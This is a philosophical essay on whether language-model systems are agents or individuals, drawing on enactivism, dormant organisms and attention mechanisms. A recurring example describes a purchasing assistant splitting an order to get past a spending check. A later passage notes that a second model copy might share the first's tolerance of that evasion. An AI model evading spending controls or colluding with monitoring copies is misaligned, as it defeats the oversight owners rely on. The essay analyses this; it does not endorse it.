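The cell takes in food $F$ and releases waste $W$, and $M$ forms a membrane that holds the reactions together. The membrane decays, so $B$ has to yield new $M$ fast enough to replace it. The membrane also has to admit food slowly enough that the cell doesn't burst and quickly enough that the reactions don't run down. These standards follow from what the cell needs to go on existing, rather than from anyone's decision.

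A system needs to do more than maintain itself to be an agent, though. A tornado sustains its own pattern for a while, but it cannot counteract changes in the weather. Barandiaran finds the first hint of agency where a system begins to control some of the conditions it depends on, as the protocell does through its membrane.

A bacterium swimming towards sugar does this more visibly. It makes its own parts and membrane, which gives it individuality. Sugar feeds that process and poisons damage it, so some surroundings are good for the bacterium and others bad. It also changes how its flagella rotate, which tends to bring it to where there is more sugar. It detects only whether the sugar concentration is rising or falling as it swims.

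Barandiaran and colleagues specify that the bacterium's metabolism must influence its steering. This condition matters because a bacterium can also steer by receptors that respond to a chemical regardless of how well the cell is doing. They leave open whether behaviour counts as action if it helps an organism but comes from a mechanism that works separately from the rest of it, such as a reflex. If they excluded such behaviour, much of what simple organisms do would not be action, but including it would make the link between the norm and the behaviour much looser.

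Their test cases show how the conditions come apart. The last row gives the verdict of Barandiaran and Almendros on language models.

| Case | Own individuality | Source of the activity | Own norm | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if it benefits the cell | No |
| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
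| Kitten warmed by its mother | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Bacterium steering by its metabolism | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Language model | No | In part | No | No |

### Habits as self-maintenance

The definition requires a network of processes in which each one depends on at least one other, enables at least one other, and would run down if isolated. It does not mention metabolism. Living things meet the definition, but Barandiaran and colleagues hold that life is not necessary. Their main example of another way to meet it is habit.

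A violinist's playing maintains their skill, and the skill, along with a practice routine and a place in an orchestra, leads to more playing. If the violinist stops for a year, much of the skill fades. A wrong note is a failure by the standards of this way of life, and it matters even if the violinist's survival isn't at stake. Barandiaran and Almendros describe a person as a mesh of such habits, which lasts because the person keeps acting on it. They see their own struggle to write a good paper as partly an effort to go on being philosophers.

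Birhane and McGann (2024), in *Large Models of What?*, extend this argument to relations between people. They describe *precariousness*, the tendency of a self-sustaining network to break down unless its own activity maintains it, in the living body, skilled movement and social interaction. A conversation is precarious because it can go wrong at any moment and the speakers have to keep repairing it. Birhane and McGann find no such precariousness in language models and conclude that these models are not linguistic agents in the way people are.

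### The verdict on language models

Barandiaran and Almendros argue that a language model does not meet the individuality condition because people and other machines maintain it, and it plays no part in producing itself. They add that it is hard to say which part of the system would be the individual.

Barandiaran and Almendros think that models also fail the normativity condition, because the quantity that training minimised was set from outside and nothing a model does puts its existence at risk. As evidence, they mention that a model can often find its own mistakes, but only when asked. This evidence is weaker now, since models that reason at length often correct earlier steps without being asked. But Barandiaran and Almendros can explain such corrections without giving up their conclusion. On their view, training on text that people wrote for their own purposes makes the output *purpose-structured*,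 and later tuning makes it *purpose-bound*, meaning that it stays within limits people find sensible. A model can therefore produce all the steps of a purposeful activity with no concern for whether it succeeds.

The asymmetry condition fails only in part. The prompt sets a model run in motion, but each token the model adds changes the input for the next. A scaffold with memory and tools lets the model do more of this, so it partly shapes the conditions that determine its later behavior. The purchasing assistant's use of Monday's note on Thursday is a modest form of this modulation.

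Being idle between calls therefore counts against a prompted system less directly than one might expect. Modulation can be occasional. The trouble is that in a self-maintaining system some processes have to go on between actions to hold it together, whereas the assistant has none and needs none. (Some organisms also stop their metabolism for long periods and later resume it, which makes this a harder test than it looks.)

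### The interlocutor automaton

Even if language models are not agents, they do things that no earlier machine did. To name what these models are, Barandiaran and Almendros first distinguish operations from actions. An *operation* is a sequence of events that somebody can interpret as leading to an end, and a machine can carry one out. An *action* has its end set by the agent who performs it. A *task* is anything that can be done as either, depending on who does it. For example, a calculator adds up a column of figures as an operation, while a bookkeeper does it as an action.

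A language model is then an *interlocutor automaton*. It is an automaton because it completes long sequences of operations without supervision but does not set its own norms. It is an interlocutor because it can hold up its side of a conversation and because it stands between its users and the mass of human writing it was trained on, as a "library-that-talks". The experience of talking to someone is real, but the user supplies part of it by treating the model as a partner. *Incorporating Machine-Others* (2026) similarly argues that because the model lacks linguistic agency, the person has to work harder to keep the exchange meaningful.

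The account fits a chat better than it fits the split order. On Thursday nobody was talking to the purchasing assistant, so there was no user to complete the interaction. Splitting the order was an operation by these definitions, but no human performed the corresponding action, because nobody had decided to get round the spending check. Barandiaran and Almendros are right to worry that calling models agents can misplace human responsibility. But denying that models are agents doesn't show which human should answer for an operation that no human chose.

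### Does the regress make assigned identity useless?

The regress shows that some identities are more basic than others, because if people give the purchasing assistant its identity, those people can't all have got theirs in the same way. But the argument works only if every agent has an identity that doesn't come from others, and the regress shows only that some things do. The chain can end with people who have such an identity, and the identity they give the assistant can still be used. Similarly, a banknote has value only because people accept it. Those people don't exist because others accept them, yet a debt in banknotes is a real debt.

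Much everyday accountability relies on identities that people assign. A car doesn't mark itself off from its surroundings, but its number plate lets the police link speeding offences in March and May and trace both to the registered keeper. A company could likewise give the purchasing assistant an account number and log every call under it. A supervisor would then see Thursday's two orders side by side and could block the next pair. Jonas's distinction gives no reason to think this would fail.

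Assigned identity is weaker than owned identity in one respect, because people can redraw an assistant's boundary when it suits them but cannot redraw a bacterium's. After the split order, the firm that supplied the model may insist that the agent was the whole installation, while the firm that supplied the scaffold may insist that it was the model. This is a good reason to settle the assistant's boundary in advance, in a contract or a rule, but it does not show that the assistant has no boundary.

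Barandiaran and colleagues can't entirely eliminate the observer's role either. They concede that the person building the model often decides whether to treat a change as a modulation of the interaction or as part of it. Their account of asymmetry rests on that difference, so an observer's choice has some influence even on whether the bacterium counts as the source of what it does. They say a principled criterion would be highly desirable, but do not claim to have one.

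### Can training supply norms?

*Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2026) holds that language models neither evaluate themselves nor have their own standards of success. The claim about self-evaluation is now hard to defend without qualification. Some models correct themselves while reasoning and, as Barandiaran and Almendros describe, also criticised and revised their own answers against a list of written principles during training. But people wrote those principles, so the claim that models lack their own standards still holds.

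However, a standard's outside origin can't be a decisive objection, because people get most of their standards from parents, schools and trades. Barandiaran and colleagues allow for this. They say that a social norm becomes an individual's own when the individual adopts it, acts by it and, most importantly, is affected by success or failure in meeting it.

During training, how an output scores does make some difference to the model. When an output scores badly, the training procedure adjusts the weights, and the dispositions behind the output weaken or disappear. In an ordinary deployment the weights are fixed, so this stops. The model that split the paper order was just as disposed to split orders afterwards, whether or not anyone complained. Its dispositions did not change with use the way a violinist's habits change with every month of playing or not playing.

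A model that kept learning from the results of its orders would come closer, but Barandiaran and colleagues would still exclude it if it only optimised a function that somebody else had fixed. A critic may reply that natural selection fixed the bacterium's norms too, but enactivists have a good answer: those norms depend on the bacterium's present organisation, not its history. If a chemist assembled an identical bacterium from scratch, it would need sugar just as much. A trained model has no comparable need, since it would run equally well if its training had taught it to prefer bankrupting the company.

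Training can give a system standards that it applies consistently, including to its own work, but training alone does not make the system's existence depend on meeting them. Whether the standards still count as the system's own norms depends on the seventh step, which has weaker support than the other steps. Barandiaran and colleagues show that survival is one source of norms that needs no observer, but they do not rule out that a stable disposition to apply a standard could be another.

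### A system that pays for its own computing

One way to give a language model something to lose is to make it earn the money it needs to keep running. Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) tried this in *OpenLife*, running six agents on a modified version of OpenClaw for about twelve weeks up to mid-June 2026. Each call reduced an agent's budget, and running out of money counted as death. The agents could write, publish, trade messages and change how often their heartbeat woke them.

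None of the agents came close to supporting itself. They started with a fixed balance of 600 dollars, and none earned enough to keep going before the money ran out, so from 9 May the researchers paid a basic income of 15 dollars a day. The first outside income came on day 85, when a stranger paid 5 dollars for a book of essays by an agent called sami. Masumori and colleagues do not claim to have achieved a closed self-sustaining loop or *autopoiesis*, the biologists' term for a system that produces itself. They also found that a model that competently solves problems it is given is much weaker at finding the problems it must solve to stay in business.

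The agents did become more active on their own, but it is hard to say why. Masumori and colleagues deleted OpenClaw's standard instructions that the model had no independent goals and must not pursue self-preservation, and told the agents that they were artificial life. Spontaneous messages rose steeply afterwards, but the researchers acknowledge that they can't tell which behavior emerged on its own and which came from what they had written into the prompt.

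Even a richer OpenLife agent would differ importantly from a bacterium, which has to work just to stay in one piece. Early in the experiment, a heartbeat used up most of the daily budget by waking an agent every five minutes, only for it to go back to sleep. Only calls cost money, so an agent that nobody ever called would never have died. Charging rent for storage, and deleting the files of any agent that didn't pay, would remove this difference.

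Suppose such an agent paid all its bills for a year by selling its writing. The sales would pay for the calls and the storage, these would make more writing possible, and each process would stop without the others. This looks like the interdependent network in the definition, with the provider's data centre as part of the environment, as sugar is for the bacterium. Barandiaran would object that machines need people to design and maintain them. But he gives this as a reason not to *begin* an account of agency with machines, and he counts governments as agents although people design and run them. So a system that paid its own bills would arguably meet the conditions, at least if they are read as allowing processes other than metabolism.

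AI agents may come closer to maintaining themselves through habit than through money. OpenLife agents rewrite the files that describe their policies and character, and the next session starts from those files, so a way of behaving can persist because the agent keeps acting on it and writing it down again. The software also prunes and reweights their memories. This resembles the violinist's case more than keeping up a bank balance does, although ordinary notes, unlike skills, don't fade when unused.

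It is unclear whether anyone buying office supplies should want an assistant that must maintain itself. Barandiaran and Almendros suggest that current models' lack of autonomy may be a safety feature, because a system able to create its own norms could also revolt. A purchasing assistant that had to stay solvent would have its own reason to take commissions from paper suppliers. Requiring it to stay solvent also wouldn't make it easier to find out who split the order.

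### The functionalist reply

*Functionalists* define a mental state by the role it plays between inputs, other states and outputs. For example, you read that it will rain, you know what umbrellas are for, and you take one. On this view, a system whose states combine in this way has the belief and the goal, whatever it is made of and whoever keeps it running. Barandiaran and Almendros accept that functionalism makes it difficult to deny that systems like ChatGPT are agents. A functionalist could add the case of a patient whose heart, lungs and kidneys have all failed. Machines and nurses keep the patient alive, but the patient can still make plans, sign a will and break a promise.

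Enactivists can answer the hospital case by pointing out that most of the patient's cells are still maintaining themselves, as is the network of habits and commitments that makes up the patient's character. Their more general answer is that functionalism attributes agency too easily. *A Matter of Time* (2026) lists a flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell, all of which show stable or recurrent behaviour. If an observer may attribute agency to any system that seems to prefer some state, the concept can no longer distinguish norms that the system generates from functions that a user imposes. Birhane and McGann compare models and speakers to an Airbus and a hummingbird, and say that a model's output is not the same phenomenon as human language, just as the aircraft is not a guide to how the bird flies.

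An Airbus does fly, so the comparison also supports the functionalist view that very different means can achieve a similar result. The point about the thermostat is stronger, because a standard that matters to a system's own survival differs from one that matters only to its user, and a theory that ignored this would miss something. But a functionalist can recognise the difference and still call both kinds of system agents, just as we can distinguish employees from owners without denying that both work.

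The two camps are also closer than this exchange suggests. According to *Interoceptive machine framework* (2026), strict enactivists tie autonomy to metabolism, while "soft" ones accept artificial forms of self-maintenance. Dropping the requirement of life doesn't automatically make language models agents. *Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) argues that any agent, whether biological, artificial or institutional, needs three mechanisms for managing information and a fourth to take over when those fail. It concludes that AI systems built on optimisation do not qualify, because others evaluate them against norms that do not govern them.

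### "Not autonomous" and "not an agent"

Even if every step of the argument holds, it shows only that a language model is not an *autonomous* agent in the enactivist sense. The model, or the model plus scaffold, could still be an agent for some purposes. Barandiaran and colleagues do not expect their definition to fit every legitimate use of the word and prefer to call it a definition of minimal agency. Barandiaran and Almendros think language models with the right extensions may already deserve the name "autonomous agent" if it just means an automatic system that is efficient at a sequence of tasks.

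Others deliberately use the word in such a sense. *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) uses an instrumentalist definition that requires no mental representations, so that its classification can cover what artificial agents do even when human design guides all of it. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) sorts agency into levels and notes that discussions of morality and free will usually assume the highest level, while explanations that attribute goals can begin at the lowest.

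The stronger conclusion depends on a further premise, that every purpose for which people call something an agent requires it to maintain itself. Barandiaran and colleagues come close to saying this when they write that their three conditions seem to characterise most uses of the notion, including legal ones. The claim is doubtful for law. Fourie observes that an entity's acts can have legal consequences even if it doesn't meet the requirements of moral agency, and a company's legal status has never depended on whether it repairs its own boundary.

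The premise is more plausible for some purposes than for others. Someone who wants to predict whether the purchasing assistant will split another order needs to know its instructions, tools and dispositions, not whether it has a metabolism. A supervisor who wants to stop it needs a defined system boundary and a log. The premise is strongest when an agent is supposed to bear the consequences of what it did. A fine or a shutdown does not harm the assistant in the way that losing sugar harms a bacterium, so anyone who proposes to penalise the assistant itself, rather than the people behind it, has to explain what it stands to lose.

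## What dormant, parasitic and clonal organisms show

Enactivists base their account of agency on the constant upkeep of a living cell, but some cells stop all upkeep for centuries and then resume it. Other organisms are active only inside other organisms' cells, or grow in ways that leave biologists disagreeing about how many individuals there are. Each case resembles a prompted system in some respect, but each comparison is easy to overstate.

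### Spores, seeds and tardigrades

When food runs out, the soil bacterium *Bacillus subtilis* can become a spore. *Dry versus wet dormancy* (Youk, 2026) describes a genetic programme lasting several hours that dries out the core of the cell, wraps the DNA in protective proteins and encloses everything in a stiff wall. Water makes up about 35 per cent of a dormant core's weight, compared with about 80 per cent after germination. A test protein that moves freely in the revived cell moves at least 10,000 times more slowly in the spore. *Early activation of bioenergetic metabolism powers bacterial spore germination* (Gupta, Caldbeck and colleagues, 2025) reports that bacterial spores can survive for thousands of years and still become active cells in about an hour.

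Some plants and animals can also survive long periods of dormancy. *A novel nematode species from the Siberian permafrost shares adaptive mechanisms* reports roundworms that revived after about 46,000 years in frozen ground, and mentions a lotus seed that sprouted after 1,000 to 1,500 years. Tardigrades, eight-legged animals mostly under a millimetre long, shrivel when they dry out and revive when they get wet. *How long can tardigrades survive in the anhydrobiotic state?* (Roszkowska, Gołdyn and colleagues, 2023) gives their best-documented record for surviving in this dried state as about 20 years. Biologists use the word *cryptobiosis* for a state in which metabolism reversibly stops or becomes too slow to measure.

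It is hard to prove that metabolism ever stops completely. Clegg (2001), in *Cryptobiosis*, argues that it must stop in a very dry animal. Below about 0.1 grams of water per gram of dry matter, the animal has too little water to wet its proteins, so stray chemical reactions may continue but the controlled, linked reactions that make up a metabolism cannot. Gilmore, in *What it is to die*, cites a test that could detect metabolism at 0.01 per cent of the normal rate and found none in dried roundworms. *Life's Mechanism* nevertheless holds that frozen tardigrades are alive because they metabolise extremely slowly. Some dormant organisms are clearly more active. Youk reports that the spores of baker's yeast stay wet and keep making a little RNA and protein.

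Gilmore thinks a dried tardigrade is neither alive nor dead. On this view, it isn't alive because living, like digesting, is something it would have to be doing at the time, and it isn't dead because it hasn't lost the capacity to live. Opponents count the capacity itself as life, so they consider the tardigrade alive. This dispute need not affect unity, because both sides can say that the animal that dried out is the one that later crawls away. Clegg concludes that an organism's structure is more fundamental than its activity.

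Identity must depend on more than structure and capacity, though, as a thought experiment about cats shows. The philosopher Peter van Inwagen holds that particles make up a larger object only if their activity constitutes a life. A frozen cat then seems to stop existing until it thaws, so he also allows particles whose present state results from a life. In *Cryptobiosis and Composition*, Skowronski imagines a scientist who prints an exact duplicate of the frozen cat. The duplicate has never lived, so under van Inwagen's rule its particles don't make up a larger object, even though it is internally identical to the original. Skowronski proposes instead that particles make up an object if they are disposed to engage in the activity of a life, which would count both frozen cats as objects.

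That establishes when there is a whole cat, but not which cat is yours. If you had left your cat with the scientist, you would want the original back, not the duplicate. Being the same cat seems to require the right history as well as the capacity to resume. A provider can copy a model's weights to a hundred servers, and every copy will have the same capacity to run. So an idle model's capacity to resume is a reason to say that it still exists as something that could act, but it doesn't establish which copy, if any, is the one the manager instructed on Monday.

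### What a spore brings to its own revival

An idle model's weights are unchanged after a year on a disk, while dormant organisms deteriorate. Roszkowska and colleagues describe an experiment on dried lichen in which survival among one species of tardigrade fell from 91 per cent to almost nothing in under four and a half years. In their own trials of up to 240 days, tardigrades that had been dry for longer took longer to become active. Yeast spores gradually lose the enzymes that read their genes, and Youk reports that badly depleted spores can take around 12 hours to begin germinating once food returns.

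A spore, however, does much more of the work of restarting. *Levels of L-malate and other low molecular weight metabolites in spores* reports that dormant *Bacillus* spores contain little or no ATP, the molecule that powers most work in a cell, but store fuel from which they can make it as soon as germination starts. Gupta and colleagues found that energy metabolism restarts almost immediately, whereas most biologists had thought it restarted only after water had flowed back in. In *Bacillus megaterium*, electrons began moving into the respiratory chain nearly half a minute before the usual signs of germination.

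A file of weights has nothing comparable, since the processor, the electricity and the software that loads it must all come from outside. The model plus scaffold on a working server is a closer match, because it needs only a message, much as the spore needs only nutrients and water. It may also share a crude form of memory with the spore. A brief pulse of nutrient makes spores more likely to germinate at a second pulse, although *Thioflavin-T does not report on electrochemical potential and memory* (Li, He and colleagues, 2023) disputes a recent explanation of how they retain the effect.

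The larger difference is repair. DNA damage builds up during dormancy, and *Processing of stalled replication forks in Bacillus subtilis* puts the repair period at 10 to 70 minutes after nutrients arrive. Rangel-Mendoza, Valenzuela-García and colleagues (2025), in *Germination and Outgrowth of Bacillus subtilis Spores Deficient in BER and DisA*, found damaged DNA bases in normal dormant spores, but most of the damage disappeared as the spores grew. Mutants lacking three repair enzymes kept many more damaged bases and were slow to start growing. *Bacillus subtilis Spore Resistance to Simulated Mars Surface Conditions* reports that spores lacking another repair enzyme were about 300 times as sensitive as normal ones to simulated Martian conditions with ultraviolet light. Drying breaks many of the chromosomes of rotifers, another group of microscopic animals. Nautilus' *The Animals That Exist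 Between Life and Death* (2025) reports that they move again within five to ten minutes of getting wet and put their DNA back together in about half an hour.

If a disk fault corrupts a model's weights, the storage software or an engineer restores them from a backup, and the model plays no part in the repair. A model also doesn't have to prepare for a pause or do anything to survive one, because nothing in it runs down. Yeast cells can slow down only so far. Below a certain rate, harmful by-products accumulate faster than the cells can deal with them, and the cells die. A model could produce one token a year and still output the same text.

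The purchasing assistant's idle days between Monday and Thursday do not by themselves divide it into two agents. A dried spore can stop maintaining itself for centuries, and if the same organism revives, its unity has survived the halt. Enactivists can accept this and still press their main objection, which is that the assistant doesn't maintain itself even while it is running. A spore, by contrast, is made by a self-maintaining cell and becomes one again when it revives.

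### Viruses

A virus particle is a set of genes in a protein shell. It has no metabolism and no ribosomes, the structures that build proteins in cells. When its genes enter a suitable cell, the cell's ribosomes use them to make the proteins for new particles. The virus T4 can produce a hundred or more new particles in one *E. coli* bacterium in roughly half an hour. Outside a host, the particle does nothing. Polytechnique Insights' *How to put life on hold… or die temporarily* mentions giant viruses from frozen Siberian soil that can still infect amoebas after nearly 50,000 years.

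Biologists have long argued about whether viruses are alive. Moreira and López-García, in *Ten reasons to exclude viruses from the tree of life* (2009), argue that they are not, because viruses have no metabolism and cannot copy themselves or evolve without cells. The virologist Patrick Forterre thinks such arguments mistake the virus particle for the virus. He compares the particle to a seed and says the living stage is the infected cell, which he calls a *virocell* because it now produces viruses instead of more cells. A critic can answer that the cell was already alive, so the virus has only redirected the cell's life.

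Something can need a host and still count as living. *Chlamydia* bacteria can multiply only inside other cells, but biologists consider them alive because they have their own ribosomes and build their own proteins.

There is a similar disagreement about agency. The virus lambda, which infects bacteria, either multiplies at once and bursts the cell or inserts its genes into the host's DNA and stays there. It tends to stay when several particles have infected the same cell, a sign that uninfected hosts may be getting scarce. Biologists routinely call this a decision, and treating lambda as though it wanted as many descendants as possible predicts the pattern fairly well. But lambda doesn't meet the enactivist conditions, since it neither produces nor repairs itself. A sceptic can add that natural selection explains the pattern without the virus having any goal.

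Weights on a disk are like the virus particle in that they do nothing alone and their effects depend on a machine that can read them. Forterre's point also applies to models, because someone who finds no agent in the file has looked at the wrong stage and should look at the model while it runs. The point is arguably stronger for models than for viruses. The critic could credit the life of an infected cell to the cell, but a server with no model on it has no purchasing goals or plans, so any that appear during a call can't have come from the server. An enactivist would reply that the true host is the people who wrote the training text and gave the instructions.

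The two spread differently, which limits the comparison. Lambda's genes persist because they get cells to copy them, often at the cells' expense. A company installs a purchasing assistant to buy paper, and the assistant's files need not do anything to get copied. So the virus is poor evidence that a dependent system must have interests opposed to its host's. It does show that dependence on outside machinery is a reason to examine the combined system before denying that there is an agent.

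### Aspens and siphonophores

Pando is a stand of quaking aspen in Utah. *The Pando Problem* (Kulveit, 2025) describes it as around 47,000 genetically identical trees that share a single root system and together weigh 6,600 tons. Felling one tree leaves the others standing, so it is also natural to call each tree an individual.

A siphonophore such as the Portuguese man o' war, by contrast, looks like one jellyfish but is a colony of units called zooids, each with the basic body plan of a separate polyp or jellyfish. The zooids all come from a single fertilised egg, through budding, and then specialise. Some catch prey, while others digest it, swim or reproduce. A swimming zooid cannot feed itself.

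The number of individuals depends on why one is counting. In the last column of the table, forty offices each have a purchasing assistant with its own memory file, and all forty assistants use the same model.

| What is being counted | Pando | Siphonophore colony | Forty assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sets of genes, or of weights | One | One | One |
| Units that share supplies and fail together | One by its roots, about 47,000 by its trunks | One | Forty |
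| Units that selection keeps or removes | Disputed | Mainly the colony | Mainly the model version |

Biologists disagree about whether a new Pando trunk is offspring or just growth, so how selection applies to Pando is disputed. In *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (2009), the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith gives weight to whether a new unit starts from a narrow bottleneck, such as a single cell. A siphonophore colony starts this way, while an aspen trunk sprouts from a piece of root, which makes it look like growth. But aspen trunks also die one at a time and can produce seeds.

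The choice has practical effects in the forty offices. If one office owes a supplier for paper, the supplier needs to know which installation placed the order. If the model tends to split orders to get past spending checks, all forty installations probably have the problem, and the provider has to correct the model they share.

Kulveit thinks individuality in AI systems is often more like a plant's than a person's, or at least as strange. Besides the conversation, the model and the persona, Kulveit considers two wider candidates for the individual: a family of models with the same name and character, and a loose collective of AIs that have learned from similar text. Kulveit also mentions grafting. Most commercial apple trees combine the roots of one variety with the fruiting branches of another, and growers name the tree after its branches because these determine the apples. Thursday's purchasing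 assistant was a similar graft, with a new model on an old scaffold. By the same reasoning, we should look to the model to predict the assistant's next order, and to the scaffold to find out what it has already spent.

According to Kulveit, people who treat an AI system as a human-like individual may expect steadier goals than it has and overlook how far separate copies can act in concert without communicating. Kulveit suggests holding a toothpick in each hand and making the hands fence. A real fight is hard to produce because the same brain controls both hands. A company that asks a second copy of its purchasing model to look for split orders may have a similar problem, since whatever led the first copy to treat splitting as acceptable could lead the second to do the same. Kulveit advises researchers to check whether a safety argument still works when they count the individuals differently.

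The advice is sound, though the post supports it with analogies and some short stories that ChatGPT wrote rather than experiments. The aspen comparison is also imperfect, because Pando's trunks grow from common roots that can carry water and sugars between them. Two conversations with the same model share weights that neither can change, so nothing passes from one to the other unless a scaffold carries it. They are more like cuttings from one tree planted in two gardens. We can reasonably expect both to behave the same way, but their likeness is a poor reason to hold one to a promise that only the other made.

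### Sleep, anaesthesia and amnesia

The common reply to worries about idle time, that people also sleep, is weaker than it sounds because little of a sleeper's activity stops. In dreamless sleep the heart beats, the brainstem keeps the lungs working, and the cortex fires in slow waves, about one per second. Maquet and colleagues, in *Cerebral glucose utilization during sleep-wake cycle in man* (1990), found that the brain used roughly 40 per cent less glucose in deep sleep than when awake. General anaesthesia reduces brain activity further, and Alkire and colleagues, in *Cerebral metabolism during propofol anesthesia in humans* (1995), measured a fall in metabolism of a little over half. Even then the brain is far more active than an idle model, and the body continues to heal cuts and replace cells.

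Extreme cold is a better comparison than sleep. The New Republic's *Cryogenic Preservation Is Changing What It Means to Be Dead* describes how the heart stops when the body cools to about 75 degrees Fahrenheit (24 degrees Celsius). The brain's electrical activity ceases very soon afterwards, yet doctors can sometimes revive the person. Surgeons use this effect to stop a patient's blood flow for perhaps half an hour while they repair a major artery. Nobody thinks that the patient's debts or marriage lapse in the meantime. Human unity therefore doesn't depend on unbroken brain activity, which the example of sleep can't show. The chilled cells are still alive and using some energy, however, so this isn't a complete stop. Human embryos do survive freezing, but no adult has. DeGrazia (2021), in *Notes to The Definition of Death*, thinks that someone in such a state would seem neither alive nor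 dead.

Amnesia can impair memory while leaving other abilities intact. In 1953 a surgeon removed parts of both temporal lobes from Henry Molaison, who had severe epilepsy. Afterwards he could form almost no lasting memories of events. The psychologist Brenda Milner had him trace the outline of a star while seeing the page only in a mirror. He became much better at it over three days, though he didn't remember having done it before. People still regarded him as the same person from day to day. He had one continuous body, kept many memories from before the operation, and could still learn some skills.

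Like Molaison, a chatbot without a memory file has no record of its last conversation. But it would not get better at tracing the star with practice, as he did, because its weights stay fixed. Molaison's case shows that one agent can lack memories of what it did yesterday, but it gives no reason to think that two conversations belong to one agent when there is also no continuous, learning brain.

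A memory file replaces some of what is missing. Kulveit compares an AI character that has moved to a new network with a person with amnesia who pieces together a life from evidence and other people's stories. A person's story can be checked against where that person was and what they did. If a nurse had given Molaison a stranger's diary, he might have believed it, but he would have been wrong, because he had been somewhere else on the days it described. But the model that ran on Thursday had not been in the office on Monday. If a technician had put another company's memory file in its folder, it would probably have followed that company's instructions in the same way, and someone could have discovered the mistake only by looking up which call had written the file.

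## What connects one step, and one conversation, to the next

A memory file only weakly links Monday's purchasing assistant to Thursday's. The links within a single conversation look much stronger, because each reply depends on what came before it. Some philosophers think this appearance is misleading and that no single partner persists through a chatbot conversation, even one that lasts only ten minutes.

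### Birch's persisting interlocutor illusion

The philosopher Jonathan Birch argues in *AI Consciousness: A Centrist Manifesto* (2025) that no being lasts from one step of a conversation to the next. He calls the impression of a lasting being the *persisting interlocutor illusion*. In the central passage, which Keeling and Street (2026) quote in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, he calls every step "a separate processing event". Ten exchanges may involve ten copies of the model in ten data centres, and only a record of the text continues from one to the next. Birch allows that a model might have momentary mental states while it computes.

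Birch's standard is psychological continuity, which many philosophers use to explain what makes someone the same person over time. In Derek Parfit's version, two moments in a life are *connected* when a mental state at one causes a mental state at the other, such as when an experience leaves a memory or someone carries out an earlier intention. They are *continuous* when overlapping chains of these connections join them. An adult may still avoid ledges because of a childhood fear of heights they have forgotten.

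Birch compares chatbots to general practice in Britain, where patients used to see the same doctor every time and now often see a new one who has read the notes. No patient would accept that word-for-word notes of each appointment made the next doctor the same person, and Birch thinks a chatbot's transcript does no more than such notes.

The data centres support Birch's argument less than they seem to. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors*, a LessWrong post, borrows Chalmers's example of an online shopping cart, which may run on servers around the world but is still a real thing that reliably holds what you put in it. Someone who thinks a conversational partner needs one continuous piece of hardware should also expect to die in a teleporter that destroys the body and builds an exact replica on Mars. That view is respectable, but Birch makes the broader claim that chatbots are not persisting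 conversational partners on any plausible theory of personal identity, including those on which the traveller survives.

The comparison with doctors also has a weakness, because a new doctor brings a different brain and past to the notes, whereas another copy of the same model has the same weights, and the text contains everything else the earlier copy had to work with. Keeling and Street point out that if the second doctor had exactly the first one's memories and dispositions, the two would presumably be psychologically continuous.

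Birch's better argument, which the LessWrong post also quotes, is that a model's internal states at one step leave its states at the next largely undetermined, partly because the software draws each token at random. The post replies with a thought experiment in which a person lists five things to do, gives each a probability, and goes for a walk because a random draw selected it. The person who takes the walk is still the person who wrote the list. This is a good answer to the point about randomness, but it assumes that one person did both things, and Birch doubts that the same is true of a chatbot. Answering him requires evidence that something inside the model passes from one step to the next.

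### What attention carries forward

Beckmann and Butlin look for this evidence in the attention mechanism. Besides the keys and values in the cache, which index and hold information about earlier tokens, the model computes a *query* for the token it is currently processing. Beckmann and Butlin compare the query to an implicit question about the earlier text, such as what somebody said before about the person now under discussion. The model compares the query with the stored keys. The better a key matches, the more of the corresponding value it adds to its processing of the current token. Each layer has several *attention heads*, which do this separately. In standard notation, the output of one head at token $t$ is

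$$o_t=\sum_{i=1}^{t}a_{t,i}\,v_i,\qquad a_{t,i}=\frac{e^{\,q_t\cdot k_i/\sqrt d}}{\sum_{j=1}^{t}e^{\,q_t\cdot k_j/\sqrt d}} .$$

Here $q_t$ is the query, $k_i$ and $v_i$ are the key and value of token $i$, and $d$ is the number of entries in a key. The weights $a_{t,i}$ add up to 1 and give each token's share of the attention.

When a model reads "Michael Jordan plays", one attention head brings information about "Michael" to the position of "Jordan". Later processing combines the two names and retrieves the fact that this person plays basketball. Another head takes that fact to the position of "plays", where the model predicts "basketball".

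Beckmann and Butlin count these links in Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta that they estimate to be at least 20 times smaller than the leading systems. When it processes the 101st token, the total is

$$8\text{ heads}\times 80\text{ layers}\times 100\text{ earlier positions}=64{,}000\text{ links},$$

each of which carries 128 numbers. Some of what they carry resembles a mental state. The plan to end Claude's couplet with "rabbit" travelled forward in this way. Beckmann and Butlin call the links *quasi-psychological*, a term that leaves open whether the model has a mind.

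The links between steps are psychological only if the numbers passed along play some of the roles that memories and intentions play in people. Having many links is not enough, since a weather simulation passes far more than 64,000 numbers from one step to the next. In a small experiment relevant to this, Beckmann and Butlin gave Qwen 3 32B, an open model from Alibaba, a conversation in which the assistant had drifted into describing itself as conscious. They then left the text unchanged but edited the cache, shifting the stored keys and values by about 15 per cent along a direction associated with the ordinary assistant character. They made this edit in 16 of the layers and only at tokens the assistant had produced.

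Beckmann and Butlin asked "who are you?" ten times. Each time, the unedited model called itself a "ghost in the machine" and the edited model called itself a language model. They asked twelve other questions and scored the answers from 0, for the ordinary assistant, to 9, for the character that claims to be conscious. The edit lowered the average score from 5.5 to 2.1.

The words were the same in both conditions, so the model was working out its character at least partly from states it had stored while processing earlier parts of the conversation, not just from the words. This is a direct answer to Birch for as long as the cache exists, though it comes from a preliminary test on one model.

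### When the server deletes the cache

When a server deletes the cache during a pause, only the text and the weights remain until the user returns. The model then rebuilds the cache by repeating essentially the same computation, except that it processes its earlier output as input instead of generating it. Beckmann and Butlin say the result can be described either as a new virtual instance that begins by repeating the old one's history or as a single instance that continues after an interruption.

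If the cache can be rebuilt from the transcript, then for a given set of weights the transcript determines the cache's contents, apart from tiny rounding differences. Beckmann and Butlin write that attention carries far richer connections than the transcript could preserve, but that can't be quite right, because the same model can recover those connections from the transcript.

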